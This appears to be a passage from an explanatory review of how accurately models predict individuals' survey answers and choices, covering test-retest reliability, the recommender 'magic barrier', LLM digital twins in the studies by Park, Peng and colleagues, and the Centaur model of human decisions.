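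How far a model could exceed test-retest agreement depends on how inconsistency is spread across people and questions. On the survey questions with two options, Park and colleagues' participants repeated 88.4% of their answers. If everyone were equally consistent on every question, a predictor that knew each person's likelier answer would be right about 94% of the time. But if most answers never changed and the rest were chosen at random, even the best possible predictor would be right only 88.4% of the time.

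An algorithm that predicts a person's next answer better than their last answer does may still not predict it better than the person could. Someone who had salad today may know that they usually have soup, and would predict soup for tomorrow.

### Answers on a scale and the correction for noise

We can treat each answer on a scale as a stable part plus noise. If people answer twice, and the noise is equally large both times and unrelated to anything else, the correlation between the two answers equals the reliability, ρ. The correlation between the stable part and a single answer is higher, at √ρ. Park and colleagues' participants had a retest correlation of 0.76 on questions with ordered answers, so a perfect predictor of the stable part could reach a correlation of √0.76, or about 0.87, with a single answer.

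*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) used this argument to estimate how good a film recommender could become. The researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same films again after six weeks, and 22 did. Three had apparently copied their old ratings. For the other 19, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. The researchers concluded that a recommender's predictions could in theory reach a correlation of 0.91 with users' ratings, which is higher because a perfect prediction would add no noise of its own, as a second rating does.

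Ahn and colleagues measured the stable part of responses to 49 survey questions that about 2,000 people answered twice, typically four weeks apart. After they subtracted the average answer to each question, 61% of the remaining variation was stable. A perfect predictor could therefore account for 61% of that variation, while the person's earlier answer could account for only about 37% (0.612 squared).

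The same reasoning explains the correction for attenuation, which Youyou and colleagues applied to friends' personality ratings. To estimate how closely a model's predictions follow the stable part of people's answers, we divide the observed correlation by √ρ. Hill and colleagues' recommender had a correlation of 0.62 with users' ratings, and ρ was 0.83, so the corrected correlation is 0.62/√0.83, or 0.68. Dividing by 0.83 itself, as we would for normalised accuracy, gives 0.75, which overstates how well the recommender did.

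The full formula, given earlier, also corrects for noise in the predictor. This correction overstates how well a noisy model will perform when people use it as it is. Park and colleagues point out that accuracy has no such correction.

Even the simpler version depends on the noise being unrelated to the predictions. Park and colleagues' participants gave a long interview and then answered the survey. Someone in a bad mood that day may have sounded gloomy in the interview and given gloomy answers too. If the model's predictions reflected that mood, they would score higher for matching something temporary. Comparing the predictions with the answers from two weeks later would test more fairly how well the model predicts the person's usual views.

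As with the friends' ratings, underestimating reliability makes the corrected correlation too high, possibly above 1. A high corrected correlation also doesn't mean that the model will correctly predict what someone says next, because the correction doesn't remove the noise from that person's answers.

### Noise and changes of mind

A person who answers the same question differently on two occasions may have misread it once or changed their mind in between. Two answers aren't enough to tell which happened, but three or more can help. Random errors such as misreading lower the correlation between answers equally at every interval, while changes of mind usually lower it more as time passes.

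Suppose people's answers have a correlation of 0.60 with their original answers after one year and 0.48 after two. Over the second year, the correlation fell to 0.8 of its value. If it fell by the same proportion through real change in the first year, the correlation with no time for change would be 0.60/0.8, or 0.75. Noise then explains the drop from 1 to 0.75, and a year of real change explains the drop from 0.75 to 0.60.

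People who retake a survey very soon may remember their first answers and repeat them, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a long interval, real changes in what people think make their answers look noisier than they are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses retests after ten days for one survey and two years for another. It treats the human figures as lower limits on reliability because real change can reduce them, but this is valid only if people's memory of their first answers has not raised the figures.

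People are inconsistent even when they have had little reason to change their minds. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses data in which people gave the same answer to pairs of identically worded personality questions about 73% of the time. Park and colleagues' participants repeated only 58% of their answers to individual personality questions after two weeks. The two groups answered different questionnaires, so the difference between 73% and 58% does not measure how much people changed over two weeks.

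Whether a change is noise also affects what an assistant should do. If a user clicks the wrong button, the assistant should go by what the user usually chooses. But if the user has become a vegetarian, going by their old choices would be a mistake, however consistent they were.

Keswani and colleagues found signs of both kinds of change in the kidney decisions. Some people's choices came to depend on fewer facts about the patients, while others' varied without a clear pattern. People whose rules became simpler may have decided what matters most, or may have got tired of weighing eight facts about each patient. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from choices alone why people's preferences change. They also found that models made 5% to 16% more errors on people whose answers and decision rules were unstable, and that the errors for these people grew over time. *On The Stability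 of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, raised the same concern about surveys that collect moral views only once.

### The magic barrier

Inconsistent ratings limit how accurately a recommender system can predict them, and researchers in the field call this limit the magic barrier. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) traces the term to a 2004 paper by Herlocker and colleagues. It traces the evidence to Hill's study and a 2009 study by Amatriain and colleagues, which both found that users rate the same item differently at different times.

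In Said and Bellogín's model, each user has an expected rating for each film, and an actual rating is the expected one plus noise. The best possible recommender would predict every expected rating exactly. Its remaining error is the magic barrier:

magic barrier = √(average variance of the noise)

If a user's ratings for an item typically vary by half a star around their average for that item, the barrier is half a star. Using the user's previous rating as the prediction would give a typical error of about 0.71 stars, because the previous and new ratings are both noisy.

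Said and Bellogín measured the barrier using a study on Moviepilot, a German film site, in which 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated. Their formula treats the average of a user's two ratings of a film as the expected rating, which underestimates the noise. If someone gives a film 7 and later 8, the formula estimates the noise at 0.5 points, while the standard correction for small samples gives 0.71.

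Said and Bellogín may also overestimate the noise, because they count changes of taste as noise and some of the original ratings may have been old. A recommender could then beat their barrier by detecting that a user no longer liked horror films. They argue that any improvement beyond the barrier is meaningless because the system is probably fitting noise, but this improvement would come from better predictions.

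Even a correctly estimated barrier is hard to use for ranking good systems. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) points out that the measured error of a perfect recommender would vary each time the same users rated the same films. In some rounds a perfect system could appear worse than its competitors, so small differences between systems near the barrier are weak evidence that one is better. One response is to reduce the noise in the ratings, and *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) describes a group of methods that do this by asking users to rate some items again.

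The film recommenders described earlier and the members' own forecasts were probably both well below this limit. If MovieLens ratings are about as reliable as those in Hill's study, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.91. The members' forecasts reached 0.69 and the best algorithm reached 0.59. Hill's figure comes from only 19 volunteers, who may have been unusually careful, but even a reliability of 0.6 would allow a correlation of 0.77.

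### Risk-taking and other economic preferences

Some preferences are much less stable than film ratings, at least as researchers measure them. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on willingness to take risks from 579,114 people, using a model that separates random error from real change over time. The table includes its estimates alongside retest correlations from other studies.

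| Measure | Interval | Reliability or retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Real change separated out | 0.61 |
| How often people do risky things (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Real change separated out | 0.60 |
| Risky choices in tasks such as lotteries (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Real change separated out | 0.25 |
| Choices in economic games (Park and colleagues) | Two weeks | 0.44 |
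| Big Five trait scores (Park and colleagues) | Two weeks | 0.86 |
| Film ratings (Hill and colleagues) | Six weeks | 0.83 |

Reliability varied widely around these averages. For questions about how often people do risky things, it was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for unethical behaviour. Most smokers will report smoking again a year later, but people may lie or cheat too irregularly to give a steady answer.

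If a task has a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect predictor of someone's stable attitude to risk would have a correlation of only 0.5 with their result on one attempt. Using the person's last result to predict their next would give an average squared error about 50% larger than predicting the group's average for everyone. A model could therefore easily beat people's own consistency on such a task with almost no information about them.

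Combining many measures cancels out much of the noise. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes a general score for risk preference based on 39 measures. The score had a retest reliability of 0.85 among 109 people who took the tests again six months later. Personality scores benefit in the same way, since each trait score in Park and colleagues' study is the sum of eight to ten answers. A model may therefore predict someone's general tendency well and still be wrong about most of their individual choices.

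The consistency figure also depends on how researchers calculate the correlation. In Park and colleagues' economic games, people divided money with a partner or contributed to a shared fund, among other choices. The correlation of 0.44 measures how well the first round predicted which players would be more generous in the same game two weeks later. When the researchers instead compared each person's five choices in the first round with their five choices in the second, the average correlation was 0.90, largely because nearly everyone hands over more money in some games than in others. The 0.44 is the right benchmark for a model's score on telling generous players from selfish ones.

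## Language-model simulations of particular people's survey answers

A language model can attempt any question that someone can put into words, even one that nobody has ever answered, whereas a recommender can predict someone's rating of a film only if other people have already rated it. Researchers build digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, to use this flexibility. A twin built from a single interview with someone could in principle answer thousands of questions that the person would never have time to answer.

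### How researchers build and test a twin

Most twins are an ordinary language model with a long prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. Park and colleagues built and tested theirs in four steps:

1. Each participant gave an interview and filled in a survey.
2. The researchers put the interview transcript, the survey answers or both into the prompt, but left out the participant's answer to any question they wanted to predict.
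3. The prompt told the model to answer exactly as this person would, and listed up to four questions with their answer options.
4. The model chose an option for each question, and the researchers checked whether the participant had chosen the same one.

The model was Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic. This method does not change the model, so the model's only information about the participant is in the prompt. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task.

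In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. Its script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of Americans' lives, and covered subjects from childhood and health to policing and household bills. The AI also came up with its own follow-up questions. Participants then took the General Social Survey and a Big Five personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

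The interview and the survey sometimes asked for the same fact, such as whether the participant was married, so a twin could have copied the answer from the transcript. The researchers checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that had a close match, leaving 150. Keeping the 27 would have raised the accuracy of the interview-based twins by about three points.

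### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

The table gives the results for the 150 questions. The last two columns show normalised accuracy, which is a plain ratio, and the corrected score, which adjusts for the baseline. Both use the formulas from the previous section.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
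| Twin with a paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

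When the model was given only a person's age, gender, race, political ideology and party, its predictions were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. With either the interview or the survey answers, the twins closed half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. With both, they closed two-thirds of it. The interview helped more with questions about work, background and religion, and the survey answers helped more with attitudes.

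The most accurate predictor was Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download and that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers. Without this training, the model scored 69.0% when given the same information. Training made little difference to the accuracy of a version given only demographic facts, which reached 62.2%.

To predict a person's answer to a question, this kind of fine-tuning needs other people's answers to the same question. Researchers who have those answers don't need a language model. Decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, reached 72.6% accuracy using only survey answers and demographic facts, about the same as the prompted twins that also had the interview. Trees trained on only 200 people's answers still reached 69.8%.

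The prompted twins had no such training, so researchers could use them on questions that nobody else has answered. But the General Social Survey is a weak test of that ability, because its results have been public for decades and the model's training text probably includes many of them.

These figures replace the well-known 85% from the first version of the study, published in 2024. That figure was a plain ratio and came from an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 150 questions, GPT-4o's interview-based twins were 65.6% accurate, which gives a corrected score of 31%. With demographic facts alone, GPT-4o was 56.2% accurate, three percentage points worse than giving everyone the most common answer.

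The current figures may still be slightly too high, because a passing mood could have affected both the interview and the answers after it. When Park and colleagues scored the twins against answers given two weeks later, the combined twins' accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The demographic twins' accuracy barely changed, so the later answers do not seem to have been harder to predict in general. If guessing the most common answer was also about as accurate as before, the combined twins' corrected score falls to about 56%.

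Consistency helped Goldberg's formulas outperform the psychologists, and the twins were consistent too. When the researchers ran the combined twins twice, the twins gave the same answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people they imitated. But Goldberg's formulas used all the evidence that the psychologists had, whereas a twin has to fill many gaps in its information about a person.

To measure these gaps, the researchers had Claude read 200 of the transcripts and look for the answer to each survey question. Claude found the answer stated outright for about 10% of the questions and at least implied for 41%. Answers about facts and behaviour were stated or implied much more often (70%) than answers about political and moral attitudes (about 25%).

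Some of the inferences were almost certain, such as that a participant who had been on disability benefits for 17 years had no supervisor at work. Others were looser, such as inferring a participant's view on the death penalty because they described themselves as very liberal. These looser inferences may well be right, but they rely on what liberals usually think.

In exploratory tests, shortening or summarizing the interview transcript reduced the twins' accuracy only slightly. Twins given the whole transcript were 69.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for those given a bullet-point summary and 67.1% for those given a random fifth of the transcript.

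### Personality and economic games

To predict a Big Five trait, the researchers removed all the participant's answers about that trait from the prompt. They correlated each participant's five predicted scores with the five actual ones. The average correlation was 0.86 for twins whose prompts included the interview and survey, compared with 0.95 for the participants' own scores two weeks later.

Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.73, since a generic profile scores well on this measure. On a scale from 1 to 5, their predictions were off by 0.65 on average, the same as predicting the average score for everyone. The combined twins were off by 0.47, about halfway between that error and the 0.30 by which people's own repeated scores differed from their earlier ones.

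Correlations across people measure how well scores show differences between people, such as who is more extraverted than whom. The interview-based twins' correlations averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for people's own repeated scores. Correcting for noise raises the twins' average to 0.61. The Facebook model described earlier had a corrected correlation of 0.56, but it was trained on tens of thousands of completed questionnaires, while the twins were given none. But the participants, like the people who kept video diaries, had already described themselves at length, including whether they struggled with depression or anxiety.

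The twins failed on the economic games. In one game, four players each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player gives nothing, but the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. The other games also measured generosity, trust or cooperation.

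The researchers put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the various prompted twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29, so none was clearly better than the average. People's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. Within each game, the combined twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.11 with how generous or cooperative players were, while people's first choices had a correlation of 0.44 with their second.

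In the interview transcripts, no participant said how they would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money is at stake. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. The best single guess on this measure is the median, so a model can beat the average without distinguishing between any two players.

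### New questions for existing twins

The General Social Survey covers many of the same subjects as the interview. A second group of researchers, at Columbia University, tested twins on less familiar subjects. They first collected a large public dataset, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Twin-2K-500*. In three sessions, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, including personality questionnaires, reasoning tests and questions about money. In a fourth session, they answered 88 of the questions again.

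Toubia and colleagues built the twins from most of the answers and kept the rest to test them. The test questions came from well-known experiments on biases in judgment and from a study of what people would pay for various products. On the measure that gives credit for near misses, the twins scored 71.7%, while people's own repeated answers scored 81.7%. The twins' score is 88% of people's own, close to the famous 85%. But random answers scored 59.2%, so the twins closed only 56% of the gap between random answers and people's own consistency. Guessing the most common answer to each question would probably have been a harder baseline to beat.

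Peng and colleagues, a larger team that included the dataset's creators, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a particular news article, apply for a particular job or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. The twins, built with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
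|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were no more accurate with the full data than with demographic facts alone, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. The full data helped the twins tell people apart, but only a little. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins could correctly pick which of two people would give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

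Noise in people's answers alone cannot explain such a low figure. Even if the answers had a reliability of only 0.5, a perfect predictor of their stable part could reach a correlation of about 0.71.

Changing the model did not help much either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Google's Gemini and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, as well as Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. The best correlation from any version was 0.23.

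Much of the problem seems to lie in the data. The researchers trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, to predict each new outcome from the same 500 answers. Even when it was trained on 650 other people's responses, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had no such examples, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. So the language model was making reasonable use of answers that contained little information about how someone would react to a new situation. For example, a person's score on an anxiety questionnaire may be almost no help in predicting whether they will share a news story.

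### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five systematic differences between their twins' answers and people's. Park and colleagues later tested their own twins for similar problems. The table compares the results, using the version of Park's twins with both interview and survey data.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins' answers were closer to the model's answers without personal data than to the person's | Twins matched the person on 73% of questions and a generic simulation on 64% |
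| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to the person's | Twins agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic prediction |
| Representation bias | Accuracy was higher for educated, well-off and politically moderate people | Gaps by education and income were no larger than those in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more trusting of people and more favourable to technology | Almost no lean towards either political side |
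| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew more and reasoned better than people | Richer data did not reduce it in the economic games |

Insufficient individuation means that the twins' answers were too close to the model's generic answer. They varied less than people's answers did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin whose answers are near the average can still be the best available forecast for one person. Under the squared-error formula used earlier for people's forecasts of their own projects, the best predictions vary r times as much as the outcomes, where r is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.20, the predictions should vary only a fifth as much as people's answers. But a pollster who used a thousand such twins would find far too few people with strong opinions.

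It is also harder than it seems for a twin's answers to be closer to the person's than to the generic model's, because people's answers vary randomly and the generic model's hardly vary. Even a twin that had someone's usual view exactly right would miss whenever that person answered differently. Park's twins still came closer to the person than to the generic simulation, so a twin can pass this test.

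Language models may stereotype people by treating them as typical members of a demographic group. In Peng's study, the full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only twins than to those of the actual people, with average differences of 0.13 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Park's study, twins based on a paragraph the participant had written leaned strongly towards the demographic prediction, but twins based on the full interview and survey did not. This suggests that a model relies on stereotypes when it has little other information.

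The twins are more accurate for some groups than for others, which is called representation bias. One cause may be that some groups appear more often in the model's training text. Another may be that moderates tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, which a cautious guess is more likely to match. In Park's study, richer data narrowed the accuracy gap between people of different political views from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered. But the accuracy gap between people who attend religious services more often and those who attend less often grew.

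In Peng's studies, the twins accepted hiring algorithms more readily than people did, found online ad targeting less intrusive, and were more likely to agree that people are fair and can be trusted. These ideological biases are hard to place on a political scale. The earlier twins of Toubia and colleagues differed from people in a more familiar political way. About 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. Park's check for political lean covered only liberal and conservative answers, so it does not rule out a bias towards technology.

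Hyper-rationality is easiest to see in questions with a correct answer. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right number, 54. In another question, a vaccine carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that has a 10% chance of killing the people it affects. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. A twin that accepts the vaccine makes the better choice but wrongly predicts a person who refused it. Some people might still want an assistant that chooses as their twin did.

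The twins did sometimes reproduce human irrationality, but mainly in experiments that psychologists had already published. For example, people often stick with a preselected option. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment and not at all in a new one. The model's training text probably included the famous result. Tests that rely on classic experiments may therefore make twins look more human than they are.

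These distortions matter most to researchers hoping to replace survey respondents with twins. Across the outcomes in Peng's study, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from people's average, roughly the error expected from asking only 8 to 10 people. In Park's study, even the best prompted twins typically exaggerated the effects of experiments almost fivefold, so a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit too few participants.

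*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing tests mainly show how well digital twins predict withheld answers, and do not establish how much data collection from real people a study could skip. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) looks for differences between people and language models in free word associations as well as survey answers.

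### Why the two teams' results differ

Park's digital twins predicted people's answers two-thirds as well as people reproduced their own, while Peng's twins did almost no better with the full data on each person than with demographic facts alone. Part of the difference arises because the two teams reported different kinds of correlation, but the current version of Park's study also gives correlations across people, the kind that Peng and colleagues use.

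On survey questions with ordered answers, the combined twins' correlation across people was 0.64, far above Peng's 0.20. This figure estimates the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, so an ordinary correlation would probably be somewhat lower. On the economic games, the combined twins' correlation was only 0.11, below Peng's. The model, the people and the data about them were the same in both cases, so the choice of questions must matter a great deal.

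Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park's combined twins from 68.3% to 72.8%. It raised the demographic twins' accuracy by almost as much, from 56.2% to 60.4%. With either model, the interview and survey added about 12 points of accuracy over demographic facts alone, so the newer model was better at answering survey questions in general but hardly any better at using information about the individual.

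A more likely explanation is that Park's questions were closer to the data in the prompt. If someone has talked about their faith for several minutes, a model can predict fairly well how they will answer a question about prayer. The survey-based twins could also use a participant's answers to neighbouring questions, such as their view of sex between teenagers when predicting their view of sex before marriage.

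In *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules on what people may build where), asking them to explain their reasoning. The researchers then gave language models part of each interview and asked them to predict the person's other views, such as whether more reliable technology would make that person more or less supportive of cameras.

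GPT-4o predicted people's answers correctly 74.7% of the time when given their interview on the same topic, but only 58.6% of the time when given their interview on a different topic, about the same as the 58.5% it managed from demographic facts alone. So it could use what someone had said about cameras to predict their views on cameras, but how they had reasoned about healthcare didn't help. A friend who had heard someone argue about healthcare might guess that they distrust authority and would dislike cameras too, although the study did not test whether friends can do this.

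Other studies also find that models capture little of what distinguishes one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. In many cases the predictions stayed close to the population average. The clearest exceptions came mostly from GPT-4 and were limited to certain traits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark, Psych-201, on which instructing an ordinary chat model to play a particular person did not improve predictions of that person's behaviour.

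The current version of Park's paper answers several of its critics' complaints. Peng and colleagues objected that the 2024 study's data were not public and that nobody could tell how much the interview questions overlapped with the survey. Park's team has since removed the overlapping questions and offered the survey answers, though not the interviews, to other academics. Three members of the team have co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

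Neither team has shown that its approach would work on the other's questions. The clearest test would be to give Park's participants Peng's 19 studies and see how much their two-hour interviews improved predictions of their answers.

### Predicting a change of opinion

An assistant that acts for someone will often meet situations that the person has not considered. Li and colleagues therefore also asked participants how their opinion would change if the facts were different. For example, they asked what participants would think of surveillance cameras if operators kept the footage for only two days and checked it only after something had gone wrong. Participants gave a new rating from 1 to 10 and rated how much various reasons mattered to them on a 5-point scale. The models predicted these answers, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within two points for the opinion or one point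 for a reason.

| | Current views | Views if the facts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| People's own repeated answers | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Corrected score, GPT-4o | 47% | 18% |
| Corrected score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 38% |

Both models did worse at predicting how views would change, even though people were about as consistent on these questions as on the others. The corrected scores are rough because people's consistency was measured in only 13 participants.

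The models' most common mistake was failing to predict that an opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time, but it got the direction of change right 89% of the time. Longer interview excerpts did not help. For 43% of participant-topic pairs, the tested model's accuracy was the same however much of the interview the researchers included.

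Assuming that a person's opinions stay fixed is a serious weakness in a twin that makes decisions for them. Suppose a tenant has told an assistant that they would never live on a main road. They might still be happy to take a flat on one if it had triple glazing and a garden at the back, but an assistant that made this assumption would reject the flat without mentioning it.

### The missing comparison with people's own forecasts

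None of these studies asked participants to forecast their own later answers, so none directly tests whether a twin can predict people better than they can predict themselves. Test-retest agreement gives a rough idea of how well people would do. Someone who expected to repeat all their answers two weeks later would have been right 79.5% of the time on Park's questions, while the best prompted twins matched 70.7% of those later answers. On ordinary survey questions, people could probably predict their later answers better than their twins could, just by reporting what they think now.

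In Li and colleagues' test of changing opinions, a model cannot beat the person, because the person's own forecast is treated as the correct answer. Participants said how they thought the new rule on camera footage would affect them, but they never experienced it. If someone's forecast was wrong, a model that correctly predicted their real reaction would score lower.

Twins may have a better chance of beating people's forecasts of their own behaviour. Players in an economic game might overestimate their own generosity, as the students in the daffodil study did. Twins that did no better than the group average could then still be more accurate than the players' own forecasts, even if they could barely predict which players would share the most.

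## Forecasting choices and life outcomes

Digital twins were poor at predicting which players in an economic game would share the most money. The twins had to infer this from interviews and survey answers, but other models learn directly from records of people's choices. These models are accurate in some laboratory tasks but much less accurate at predicting what happens to people over several years.

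### Choices between gambles

Much of the laboratory research uses choices between gambles, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of these choices, assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each extra dollar matters less as the gain or loss grows.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes two competitions to predict people's choices between gambles. Psychological theories did best in the first, in 2015. In the second, which provided 210 pairs of gambles to learn from, even fairly generic machine learning models outperformed the theories.

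Combining psychological theory with machine learning worked better still. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019, published in a journal in 2025), Plonsky and colleagues gave a machine learning model the predictions of BEAST, a theory that assumes people consider a gamble's average payoff along with a few outcomes they imagine. The model only had to learn where BEAST goes wrong, which takes less data than learning everything from people's choices.

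For *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues collected far more data, with over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems. Peterson and colleagues (2021) then trained neural networks on about 10,000 of these problems. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that this work revealed patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. A network reproduced the curve that prospect theory uses for gains and losses, although nobody had built it in. The results also showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on context in ways no theory had described.

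### Predicting a group and predicting a person

Plonsky's and Peterson's main results are about the share of people who choose each gamble, not what a particular person chooses. Shares are much easier to predict because individual differences and random errors largely cancel out in a group.

Suppose 60% of people choose a certain gamble. A model that predicts 60% is exactly right about the group, but if it knows nothing else, it will be right about only 60% of individuals. More generally, if a model knows the true share p, its expected squared error in predicting the share among n randomly chosen people is:

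expected squared error = p(1 − p)/n

With p = 0.6, the typical error is about 5 percentage points for 100 people, but 49 points for one person. Researchers need so much data because the error is large in small samples. Bourgin and colleagues had about 18 judgments per problem, so the share they observed for this gamble would typically be about 12 points from the true share.

A model that perfectly predicts the share of people choosing each option may still be useless for predicting individual choices. If everyone chooses the gamble 60% of the time, no predictor can be right about individual choices more than 60% of the time. But if half the population chooses it 90% of the time and the other half 30%, a predictor given each person's group would be right 80% of the time. The share is 60% in both cases, so it can't be used to determine how predictable individuals are.

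### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts individual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of psychology experiments written out as text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The dataset contains over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including memory tests, choices between gambles, and "bandit" tasks, in which people learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest rewards.

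For each choice, Centaur reads the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far in the experiment, then gives a probability for each possible response. The researchers scored it by averaging −ln(p) across choices, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the participant's response. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

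The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments that were not in the training data. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with psychological models designed for each kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
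| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to what new people did in experiments it was trained on, compared with 57% for the psychological models. It was more accurate than those models in all but one experiment.

Centaur's result for logical reasoning is less impressive than its improvement over Llama suggests. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions did too, assigning each answer a 20% probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

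The comparison with psychological models also gave Centaur an advantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit such a model to each person separately, using some of that person's choices to predict the others. Binz and colleagues fitted one version to everybody, because they wanted to predict people who were not in the training data. A psychological model might include a number for how quickly someone learns from a bad result. If that number is the same for everyone, the model cannot adjust to a slow learner. Centaur can, because its prompt includes the participant's earlier choices.

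### Criticisms of Centaur

Namazova and colleagues also argue that a model can predict each next choice well without being able to simulate a person. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand option 50 times, realises that it no longer brings rewards, and then chooses the right-hand one 50 times. A rule that predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the rule has to produce all the choices itself, it starts on the left and never switches.

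To test Centaur in this way, the researchers fed the model its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, some of its simulated participants never switched, and others seemed to choose at random. Centaur also made far more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must work out a hidden rule that later changes. This test was not in Centaur's training data, and a psychological model designed for the test both predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur did.

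Binz and colleagues had also run simulations and got better results. In a bandit task called the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored unfamiliar options about as often. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but found that Centaur failed to reproduce how people's choices change with the number of turns they have left. The two teams measured different features of the choices, which may explain some of the disagreement.

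Poor simulation matters little when an assistant predicts a user's next click, because it then observes what the user did. It matters more for predictions about next year, where the model has to build on its own earlier predictions without being able to correct them.

Critics also argue that Centaur may ignore much of the task. Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that it does not really understand instructions. Liu and Ding, like Xie and Zhu, found that it kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the participant's past choices. But each team tested only four experiments.

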